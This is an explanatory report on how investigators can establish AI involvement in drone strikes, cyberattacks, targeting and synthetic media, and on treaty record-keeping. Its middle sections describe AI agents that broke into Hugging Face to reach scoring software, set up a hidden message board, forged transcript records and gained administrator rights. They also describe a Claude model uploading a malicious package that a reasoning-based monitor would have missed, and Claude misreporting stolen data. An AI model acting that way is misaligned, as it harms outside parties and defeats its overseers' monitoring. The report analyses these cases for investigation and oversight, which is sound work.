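UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, thought it impossible to say whether the attack had been autonomous. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* suggests that the drones could probably recognise moving objects, but lacked other abilities that people associate with autonomy, such as weighing one objective against another. It also warns that manufacturers' claims about AI are often no more credible than denials by states that use it.

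STM (2026) has since claimed that a swarm of 20 Kargu drones destroyed targets fully autonomously in a Turkish military exercise with live ammunition. This announcement is better evidence of what the drones can do now than a brochure is, but it cannot establish what an earlier version did in Libya six years before.

Recordings of radio traffic near the convoys might have helped show whether a human was piloting the drones. Theatrum Belli argues that without sensors to intercept a drone's communications, it is hard to see how anyone could claim that it was flying fully autonomously. Recordings without any control signal would have made a human pilot unlikely, though someone could still have selected the target before launch. There is good evidence that Kargu-2s were in Libya, since Turkish sources confirmed it, but there is no good evidence that any of them chose a target there.

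### Drones recovered in Ukraine

Ukrainian investigators have had drones to examine. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published its findings on the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) lists parts mostly from China, along with a Japanese light sensor, an Irish relay and a Jetson Orin, a small AI computer from the American company Nvidia. The agency assumed that the drone navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. It also said the V2U could search for and select targets by itself.

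But the V2U also had a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, so a pilot could fly it by live video. Like the convoy drone, it may be able to attack with or without a pilot, and the parts alone are not enough to tell which happened in a given attack.

If the mobile company kept its records, they could show whether the drone's SIM card was connected at the time of a strike and how much data passed through it. Live video uses a lot of data, so a connection that carried little or none would suggest that nobody was flying the drone by video over the mobile network. Because the company is Ukrainian, investigators could request the records without Russia's cooperation.

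The examination also did not establish what the V2U's software had been trained to attack. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, an analysis from the same month, considers it quite feasible for software to recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, because they look so different from anything else the drone is likely to see. But soldiers near the front often travel in civilian vehicles, which the software would struggle to tell from local residents' cars unless it saw people in uniform getting in.

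That uncertainty matters for a May 2025 attack described by Serhii Flash, who reports on drones on Telegram. Seven V2Us formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk and reportedly dived at cars and people in the marketplace. One had coloured markings on its wings, which he said helped the drones recognise each other. The circle is some evidence that they coordinated their flight. It doesn't show whether the software misidentified the market as a military target or a person sent the drones there knowing it was a market.

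Nvidia's computers have turned up in other Russian drones. When Ukrainian officials reported one in the MS001, a version of the Iranian-designed Shahed, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sold these computers to students, developers and startups and did not supply them to Russia. The company's account fits Kallenborn's view that an AI chip proves little about how a weapon was used.

Parts are better evidence of where a weapon came from. Kallenborn cites the work of Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons and their components, as an example of hardware forensics. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence identified 93 foreign-made electronic components in the Geran-5, another Russian weapon. Such lists can help with attribution and enforcing export controls. They would add little in the convoy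 case, where both governments agree whose drone it was.

The strongest case so far is a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small winged drone heading for a petrol station crashed into a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting, says that Ukraine's military and its investigators examined the wreckage from this and several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target.

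*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the drone's wreckage contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and unencrypted object-recognition software. Ukraine's domestic security service also showed journalists two damaged guidance systems with still-recognisable Jetson parts, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026).

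This is far better evidence than the UN Panel had in Libya. Investigators can use readable code to establish that the drone could recognise certain objects, and experts from other countries could repeat the analysis if they had a copy. To establish what happened on 6 July, investigators would also need to know what the operators did. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators first directed the drone towards a specific place. That place may have been the petrol station itself, in which case a human chose the target and the software only guided the drone to it, or a wider area where the software picked out the station.

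Dubow (2026) writes in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that the drone had no connection to its operator when it chose its targets. A log that recorded the loss of the link and any target marked beforehand would best support that account. The Ukrainian investigators may well be right, but they work for one side in the war, so an international team would want to examine the chip itself and see who had held it since July.

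### How much is a missing receiver worth?

An investigator can easily misjudge such evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that of 10,000 drone attacks, 2,000 were autonomous and humans controlled the other 8,000. Before examining the wreckage, an investigator would put the chance that any one attack was autonomous at 20%.

He then finds an AI chip. Suppose 95% of the autonomous drones and 60% of the human-controlled drones have one. Next he establishes that the drone had no radio receiver, which is true of 30% of the autonomous drones but only 1% of the human-controlled ones. The table shows how many of the 10,000 drones fit the evidence at each step.

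| Evidence | Autonomous | Human-controlled | Chance the attack was autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| AI chip | 1,900 | 4,800 | 28% |
| AI chip and no receiver | 570 | 48 | 92% |
| The same, if a quarter of human-controlled drones use fibre-optic cable | 570 | 1,236 | 32% |

The chip barely changes the probability that the attack was autonomous. The missing receiver makes it nearly certain only if human-controlled drones rarely lack one, and the 1% figure leaves out drones steered by fibre-optic cable, which have no receiver. If a quarter of human-controlled drones are steered by cable, then 1,200 of the 4,800 human-controlled drones with a chip lack a receiver for that reason. Another 36, or 1% of the rest, lack one for some other reason. The chance that the attack was autonomous then falls to 32%, even though the investigator has found the same parts.

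As with the OPCW advisers' chemical matches, the result depends on how often the evidence would turn up by coincidence. For drones, that rate can change quickly. A rate based on wreckage from early in a war could badly mislead an investigator after one side had started using many fibre-optic drones.

The calculation also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent within each group: among both autonomous and human-controlled drones, those with a chip must be as likely to lack a receiver as those without one. This may not hold for human-controlled drones. A pilot with a reliable cable has less need for software that takes over when the signal fails, so fibre-optic drones may seldom carry an AI chip. If only one in ten fibre-optic drones had a chip, and 60% of all human-controlled drones still did, 246 human-controlled drones would fit the evidence instead of 1,236. The chance that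 the attack was autonomous would then be 70%.

The investigator can learn more by looking for the spool that holds the cable than by arguing about these percentages. If he finds one, a human was probably steering the drone. If the wreckage is complete enough to show that the drone never had one, he can rule out a cable and return to the 92% figure.

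## What traces does AI leave when there is no wreckage?

A drone strike usually leaves fragments to examine, but a hack of a power company's network, a computer-generated list of people to bomb or a faked voice on the phone may leave no physical evidence. The evidence is mostly computer records, which investigators have to reach before the owner deletes them.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the records that investigators need after an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser) has caused harm:

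- Activity logs cover everything that went into the system and came out of it, including the user's prompts, the model's written reasoning and each action, with times and account identifiers.
- System documentation covers the exact version of the model, its settings and recent changes. In serious cases, investigators also need to run the same model again.
- Tool records cover which tools the agent could use, how it got access to them and what they returned.

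Ezell and colleagues wrote their list with accidents and security failures in mind, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of even those incidents as "nascent". The list also suits an investigation of a banned use. An investigator can learn what a person asked for from the prompts, and can learn what the software did without being asked from the actions that followed.

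### Cyberattacks and provider logs

When an attacker uses a commercial model, every prompt goes to the provider's computers, where the provider can record it along with the reply, the time, the account, the payment and the network address. The victim sees only the commands that arrive on its own network. The provider, a third party, therefore holds the best evidence of AI's role.

That evidence may not last long. In August 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, kept prompts and replies for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers contracts under which the companies stored nothing by default. The UN team spent months negotiating access to Syria in 2013. After a delay like that, the default logs would be gone unless the provider had already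 noticed the attack.

Provider logs are hard for an outsider to forge, but an attacker who uses a stolen account can make them point to an innocent customer. The provider could also alter them. An investigator can check for alterations by comparing the provider's logs with the victim's, because the same commands should appear in both at matching times.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows how much a provider can learn from its own logs. In September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and it confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It concluded that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It gave two main reasons:

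- At peak times the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second.
- Large amounts of data went into Claude and comparatively little text came out, which suggested that Claude was sorting stolen files and not explaining things to a human reader.

No person can type or read several requests a second, so the first observation is strong evidence that nobody approved each step. It is weaker evidence that Claude was making the decisions, because a script can send requests at that speed in an order that its human author fixed in advance. The attackers had such a framework, which managed the stages of the attack. Anthropic first reported the rate as thousands of requests per second and corrected it the next day. The corrected rate still supports the conclusion, but an accused state would have used the mistake to cast doubt on the accusation.

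The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't define the unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes. The human did about 1% to 14% of that stage measured by time, but the share could be much larger if measured by decisions. Humans chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, and decided what to take. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Under a ban on attacks without human control, an investigator would care more about those approvals than about the percentage, and would want to know whether the human spent enough time reviewing Claude's work to understand it.

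The contents of the logs also needed checking. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, so someone who read only the prompts might have taken the operation for lawful work. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or secret information that was in fact public. To prove a theft, an investigator would therefore need the victim's records as well as the agent's own account.

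Outsiders could check little of this. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence but published no evidence for the attribution. According to CyberScoop, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical details, such as network addresses, that other defenders can use to look for the same attacker. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same criticism. Anthropic replied that it had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories. This lets some experts test the finding, but it would not satisfy an accused government or the states that have to judge the accusation.

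### Prompts and keys inside malware

Some malware contains evidence that it uses AI. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described LAMEHUG, a malicious program that sent written instructions to a language model on the internet and ran the commands it got back. Such a program has to contain the instructions, and it usually needs an access key, a code that identifies the customer to the model's provider. That September, researchers at the security company SentinelOne reported that they had searched collections of malware for these kinds of instructions and keys and found programs that earlier searches had missed.

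An access key can lead an investigator to an account, and a copy of the malware lasts as long as someone keeps it. But the key may have been stolen, and anyone can plant a Russian or Chinese prompt in a program to incriminate someone else.

Finding AI in a program also does not prove that anyone used the program in an attack. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first known ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for money) to use AI in this way. The program did use AI, but researchers at New York University then explained that it was their own academic prototype, so there had been no crime.

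The prototype used a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. A person who runs such a model on his own computer sends no prompts to the developer, so no provider has an account, a record of payment or a log. Any activity log is on the attacker's machine, where he can edit or delete it. Likewise, when an army runs a model on its own closed network, only the army has any logs, even if it bought the model from a company.

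Without wreckage, investigators would have to rely on a seized computer, an informant or the victim's network records. In those records, they might see that an intruder tested hundreds of systems at once and adapted to each within seconds. That would be a reason to suspect AI, but the records would not include the instructions a person had given it, which investigators would need to establish human control.

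### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside investigation of an AI-run cyberattack so far. For the investigation, two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

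The investigators received two sets of records. One was a copy of a hidden message board that the agents had set up, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. It contained more than 70,000 messages and files from the period under investigation. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators had AI agents read them and inspected selected passages themselves.

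The team also checked whether OpenAI had given them nearly all the relevant transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents that wrote well over 95% of the board's activity, although many transcripts had small gaps. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed those times and checked them against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved.

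METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had given them a cybersecurity exercise and told them to use only one specified weakness in a test program. Many of these exercises were impossible to solve, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. Nobody prompted them to attack Hugging Face, and they often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." An investigator of a drone strike would rarely have such direct evidence that software rather than a person had chosen the target.

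METR's conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked is less secure. An AI agent reviewed the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 had mentioned learning about or reaching the software that scored the exercise, and 89 had mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring software for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%. The high counts leave little doubt that the attack was connected with the exercise. But it is uncertain which aim was the main one, because most agents had mentioned both and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

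METR is frank about the limits of its work, and some are serious:

- METR agreed with OpenAI to answer only seven questions, about a period that OpenAI chose. Earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems were out of scope.
- The investigators could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had locked it away.
- At least 96 transcripts contained false records. Some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Every case the team found was a small, obvious test, but a more careful forgery might have escaped notice.
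- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights that might have let them edit it. METR thought this unlikely to have affected the evidence.
- The team relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an action was malicious.

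Investigators could remedy the last problem by having a second team analyse the same transcripts with a model from another company, much as the OPCW has two laboratories test each sample. Both teams would still depend on the company that supplied the transcripts, as laboratories depend on whoever collected a soil sample. METR could publish only what OpenAI agreed to release, though METR said it had marked any important omission.

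### What an AI system's reasoning can prove

Anthropic examined similar incidents among its own models. In four cases, Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment that corrected its first account in two ways.

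The first correction raised the number of incidents from three to four. In July, the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three, but it later discovered a set the search had missed, which contained the fourth. So it searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the search flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good evidence that there were few similar cases, but both stages could still have missed a break-in that looked very different.

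Anthropic also withdrew a claim about intent. In July it had said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. The evidence was Claude's written reasoning, in which it repeatedly said they were. By September, Anthropic had tested that explanation on the most worrying case, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

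In one test, researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. The model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions during the incident.

In another experiment, the researchers rewound the transcript to just before the model committed to the upload, added clues that the system was real, and let the model continue. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, with or without the clues. It abandoned its original route in every run only when the researchers stated unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

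The model's stated belief therefore did not explain its behaviour well. An investigator should treat an AI system's written reasoning as a detective treats a suspect's statement, as useful evidence that needs checking. Automated monitors should check it too. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

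Investigators can return an AI system to the moment of a decision, change one fact, and see whether its decision changes, which they cannot do with a person. They need the complete transcript and the same model. Anthropic had both, while METR had the transcripts but not the main model. After an attack from a private computer, an investigator may have neither. Anthropic was examining its own product, which is a reason for caution, but its September conclusions were less favourable to the company than those it published in July. METR has since agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

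### Target lists and surveillance

A bomb leaves the same crater whether an AI system or an officer identified the target. The target list, the data behind it and the approvals are on a military network that outsiders cannot access. Almost everything the public knows about such systems has come from insiders, leaked documents, contracts and copies of the software.

The best-known insider accounts concern Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, with the Hebrew site Local Call, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six anonymous intelligence officers, said that an internal check had found Lavender wrong about 10% of the time, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described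 the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

Examining a bomb site could not have revealed the 20 seconds. Six people who broadly agree are much better evidence than one, though they may have served in the same units and shared the same impressions. The 10% figure is harder to use because an investigator would need to know how the army chose its sample and how it decided who was a militant, and that information is in the army's files.

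Business records can support such accounts without revealing any secret content. In August 2025, The Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft checked its own records, including how much storage and which AI services the Israeli defence ministry had used, without reading the ministry's data. In September it said that these records supported parts of the reporting, and it cut off some services to the unit. A provider's records can confirm that a surveillance system existed and was large, but not whom it tracked or what happened to them.

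Examining a program's code can reveal more about what officials meant to do. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch analysed a phone app that police in Xinjiang used to collect information on residents, many of them Uyghurs, and report it to a central system. It obtained a copy of the app, which the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse engineered. They found that the app directed officers to gather details such as a person's blood type and electricity use, and listed 36 types of people for special attention. The code was good evidence of policy because officials had written these categories into it. It could not show how the central system weighed the information or what happened to any particular person.

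Later in 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked police bulletin that filled part of that gap. It reported that the system had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and that authorities had sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their term for the detention camps. China's embassy in London called the leaked documents a fabrication. Someone could forge a bulletin or alter an app, but it would have been much harder to make both agree with each other and with the accounts of former detainees.

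### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths, more than 110 of them children. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, an essay from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Wan, Tefera and colleagues present the strike as an example of people deferring to a machine. Citing a Military Times investigation, they write that the likely cause was old data that still classed the school as a military site. The data was in the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir supplies to the Pentagon.

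They appear to mean Livingstone's (2026) *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, which is much weaker support than they suggest. The view that the strike was a targeting failure comes from Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge of the strike. He told Military Times that the main problem "was not the AI" but how close the military site was to the school. The article's information about Maven comes from Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, whose sources said that people had given the platform outdated information.

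Other reporting supports parts of the essay's account. The evidence is strongest on the missile's origin and the age of the information. A preliminary US military investigation concluded that the missile was American and suggested that the information was old, according to The New York Times (2026). A US official and another source confirmed this to The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) also reports that senior officials said Maven had helped identify the most important targets in the campaign as a whole.

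Maven's role in targeting the school is less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Officials involved in the unpublished review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Bloomberg findings relayed in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Erfan's headline mentions only the last of these. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but his belief is weaker evidence than a record of the approval would be.

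These accounts could all be true. Staff could have left the school on an old list of military sites, Maven could have recommended it from that list, and an officer could have approved it. Whether that would break a ban on AI targeting depends on what the officer knew and had time to check. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays the most important claim on this point. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that the military ignored repeated warnings to recheck that intelligence. If the platform recorded who saw an alert and what they did next, investigators could establish whether a person had a realistic chance to stop the strike.

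Nobody outside the US government can check this yet. Much of the reporting rests on anonymous descriptions of the same unpublished inquiry, so matching reports in several newspapers are not independent evidence. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that by September, US Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, which suggests that Central Command saw poor checking as part of the problem.

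An investigator could reach a legal finding without determining what Maven did. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law requires of human planners whatever software they use.

Statistics on many strikes can't settle the question either. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied early American use of military AI in Somalia. He found that civilian harm rose after the technology was introduced, and he found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. These findings fairly challenge officials who claim that AI protects civilians. They don't show that AI caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began.

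### Watermarks, provenance records and detectors

In cases involving synthetic media, investigators usually have the recording, picture or text itself. The difficulty is establishing that AI made it, and three kinds of tool can help.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI system adds to its output. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a method for text. Before the model picks each word, a secret rule sorts the vocabulary into two groups, called green and red, and the model then slightly favours green words. If the groups are equal in size, a person who doesn't know the rule will use about 100 green words in a text of 200. If an investigator counts 140, the chance of at least that many appearing by coincidence is about one in 100 million.

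The same method is much weaker on short or edited texts. In a 20-word message, the same proportion would be 14 green words, and a human writer would use at least that many about 6% of the time. If someone rewrote the long text until only 110 green words remained, the chance of a human writer using at least that many in a text of that length would be about 9%. A missing watermark proves almost nothing, because a person who runs a model on his own computer can leave it out.

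Attackers can also remove watermarks from pictures. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo tested a removal tool called UnMarker on several leading watermarking methods. Afterwards, even the most resistant watermark was detectable in only 43% of the images. A guilty government may gain more from forging a watermark than from removing one. If it could add an AI company's mark to a genuine video of an atrocity, it could cite the mark as evidence that the video was fake.

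A provenance record is a signed statement, attached by a camera or editing program, of where a file came from and how it has changed. Any later alteration makes the signature invalid. The record can last as long as the file, but a screenshot doesn't include it, and websites often discard it. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. A signed record can also be false. In September 2025, Nikon cancelled the certificates it had issued for signing images after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture that the camera had not taken.

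Detectors look for signs of AI in the file itself, so they work without the cooperation of whoever made it. Their error rates depend heavily on which files they are tested on. Chandra and colleagues collected fakes that had circulated online in 2024 and ran leading open-source detectors on them. A standard measure of performance was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Those fakes are two years old, so an investigator in 2026 could not assume that a detector's published error rate held for the latest generators. The investigator would have to test the detector on recent examples of known origin, as the OPCW tests its laboratories with control samples.

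When someone is accused of using AI to impersonate a voice, the sender's account with the AI provider is usually better evidence than the recording. If the provider still has the log, an investigator can find the request that produced the voice, when it was made and which customer paid for it. If the sender generated the voice on his own computer, the investigator may be able to show that it was synthetic but not who made it.

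## Could weapons keep records that prove human control?

Investigators of AI use usually depend on records that the attacker or a company happened to keep. A treaty could instead require armies to record every attack by an uncrewed weapon and seal the record before anyone makes an accusation. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) describes how such records could work. Gubrud and Altmann wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want to ban autonomous weapons, and Altmann restated the idea in 2024.

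They started from the weakness of peacetime inspections, which is that an army could load different software soon after the inspectors left. It can't change an attack that has already happened, so a state would have to show that a person controlled each attack. The treaty would have to require such control, which the Geneva drafts do not.

### What the control station and the weapon record

For each attack, the control station would save:

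- the video and other data that the operator saw;
- a video of the console, with the operator's hands on the controls;
- the commands that the console received;
- codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander, who would each carry a physical key that the weapon needs in order to work.

The record would run from just before the operator selects a target until shortly after the command to attack, and the army would keep it. A device at the console would compute a cryptographic hash of the record and store the hash with the time of the command. The hash is a short code that changes if even one bit of the record changes, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its hardware and software would be known to everyone, and anyone could check what it does.

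A second glass box on the weapon would detect the weapon firing, record the time and hash the weapon's own data. Immediately after the attack, the console would send its own hash and timestamp to the weapon over the control link, and the weapon's glass box would store a copy.

Inspectors from a treaty organisation would visit periodically, check that the boxes worked and copy the codes. Altmann adds that armies could send the codes through a national server if the organisation wanted them more often. The organisation would request original records only later, when they could no longer help an enemy. Altmann expects a delay of months, probably not much more than a year.

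### One attack, from the command to the check

Suppose a drone fires a missile at a truck and flies home. The codes in this example are invented, and they are shortened because a common type of hash has 64 characters.

1. At 14:05:02 the operator marks the truck, and at 14:05:09 presses the firing button. When the record closes a second later, the console's glass box hashes it and stores 7c1e…a4 with the time 14:05:09.
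2. At 14:05:10 the missile leaves the drone. The drone's glass box notes the time and hashes the drone's own data, which gives e390…5b.
3. At 14:05:12 the console's code and time reach the drone, and its glass box stores a copy.
4. Three weeks later, inspectors copy the codes and times from both boxes. They see no video.
5. Six months later, the truck's owner says that it was delivering bread and that no human chose it. The treaty organisation requests the console's record and runs the same hash function on it. The result is 7c1e…a4, so this is the record that the army sealed on the day.

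Now suppose an official blurs the bakery's name in one frame before handing over the video. The organisation's computer returns 19d0…c7, which doesn't match. The official has no practical way to find a video that hides the name and still produces 7c1e…a4. But the mismatch shows only that the record has changed. A damaged disk would have the same effect, so an honest army would need to keep several copies.

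Investigators can also compare the times. If the drone had fired before the operator pressed the button, the command could not have caused the shot. A command that came first didn't necessarily cause the shot, because the drone could have fired on its own just after the operator pressed the button. The clocks also have to agree closely, since an error of two seconds would reverse the order in this example.

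The copy of the console's code on the drone shows that the drone and the console were in contact two seconds after the attack. Gubrud and Altmann take it as evidence of a link at the time of the attack, but a drone that had been out of contact for three minutes could have reconnected in those two seconds.

### Weapons that destroy themselves

The convoy drone carries an explosive charge, so it can't return with its glass box after an attack. Altmann suggests that such weapons send their data to the control station immediately before the attack. The station would then compute and store both hashes.

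This variant is weaker because both hashes now come from one place, where the same people could tamper with the data behind them. It also needs the control link to work at the moments most likely to matter. If jamming cuts the link at 14:02 and the drone turns towards a truck at 14:05, the station has no record of the turn the two governments are arguing about. Drones steered through fibre-optic cable suit the scheme much better, because jamming doesn't affect the cable.

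*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes another way to handle a lost link. Officers would approve a mission plan and rules of engagement in advance, and the weapon would carry them as software and return a record of its decisions when it reconnects. A drone that explodes never reconnects, so it would return no record. Even a complete record might show only that an officer had approved a plan, whereas Gubrud and Altmann want a person to select each target.

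### Has anyone built it?

Nobody appears to have built or tested the whole scheme. The closest working prototype tracks nuclear warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes this system, which Perry developed with Daniil Zhukov for possible use by the United States and Russia. Whenever one country moves or repairs a warhead, it sends the other a sealed code. At agreed intervals, the other country picks some of the codes and asks to see parts of the records behind them. The American physicist Richard Garwin proposed something similar in 1990 for NATO and Soviet forces in Europe.

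The prototype solves a problem that Gubrud and Altmann leave open. They say that a state could reveal selected details of an attack, but if the glass box computes one hash over the whole record, the organisation needs the whole record to check it. The army could not hide even the corner of the screen that shows how its sensor works. In the warhead system, a computer hashes each part of a record separately, combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, and sends only that one to the other country. To prove that a part is genuine, the owner reveals it along with the few neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the final hash. An army could therefore reveal the ten seconds of video before a command and keep the rest secret. The investigators would have to choose which ten seconds, because the army would choose harmless ones.

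The prototype also runs every record through two hash functions, one American and one Russian, and joins the results. A forger would have to break both functions, so neither country has to rely on the other's.

A thief who stole the treaty organisation's database could count an army's attacks and see when they happened, because each hash has a readable time beside it. Gubrud and Altmann write that the thief would find only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes. Perry and Zhukov put the time inside the sealed record. A drone treaty could do the same, though the organisation would then have to open a record to compare the times.

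States might also fear that the organisation would lose or swap the codes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes a civilian system that records hashes of AI agents' communications, and of human decisions about them, in a blockchain. Many computers hold copies of this ledger, so no single keeper could change a code unnoticed.

The warhead system and the drone scheme both make the large assumption that countries will enter accurate data. Perry argues that they will for warheads, because a wrong entry could mean a lost nuclear weapon and because foreign intelligence agencies might notice a false database. The first reason is weaker for drones, since losing track of one cheap drone is much less serious for an army.

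### Recording millions of cheap drones

Gubrud and Altmann meant their scheme to cover uncrewed armed vehicles of every size. Ukraine alone produced an estimated four to five million drones in 2025, according to Army Technology, and an army might doubt that anyone could keep careful records of so many.

Ukraine's practice largely removes that doubt. In June 2026, its troops logged 200,218 confirmed drone strikes in a battlefield system called DELTA, almost twice as many as in January, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026), an announcement by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. DELTA also carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, and one of its modules has replaced two paper report forms. Units have a strong reason to record what they do because they exchange videos of confirmed kills for points, which they spend on equipment, as the BBC's *Kill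 Russian soldiers, win points* describes.

Each code in the warhead prototype is 79 bytes long, so two codes for each of June's strikes would take up only about 32 megabytes. The videos would need more space. If every record held a minute of video from the operator's screen and a minute from a camera on the console, at one megabyte a second, a month's records would take up about 24 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard drives.

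Altmann calls the extra cost of glass boxes negligible compared with developing and maintaining the weapons. This is less obvious for a disposable drone. If a drone cost $500 and its glass box $50, four million boxes would cost $200 million, and most would be destroyed with their drones. An army could save most of that by fitting boxes only to control stations, which it reuses, but it would then lose the weapon's separate record. Inspectors couldn't visit millions of drones anyway, so a treaty that covers small drones would probably rely on the control stations.

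### Checking attacks at random

The treaty organisation doesn't need to examine every record. Altmann proposes letting it pick attacks at random or challenge particular ones, perhaps after seeing an outward sign of autonomy, such as an unusually fast reaction.

Suppose 2% of an army's logged attacks break the rule and anyone who opens the record of such an attack can recognise the violation. If 100 attacks are chosen at random, the chance that all of them are lawful is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of finding at least one violation is about 87%. With 150 checks it rises to 95%. The total number of attacks hardly matters, so 100 checks are about as informative for 200,000 attacks as for 10,000.

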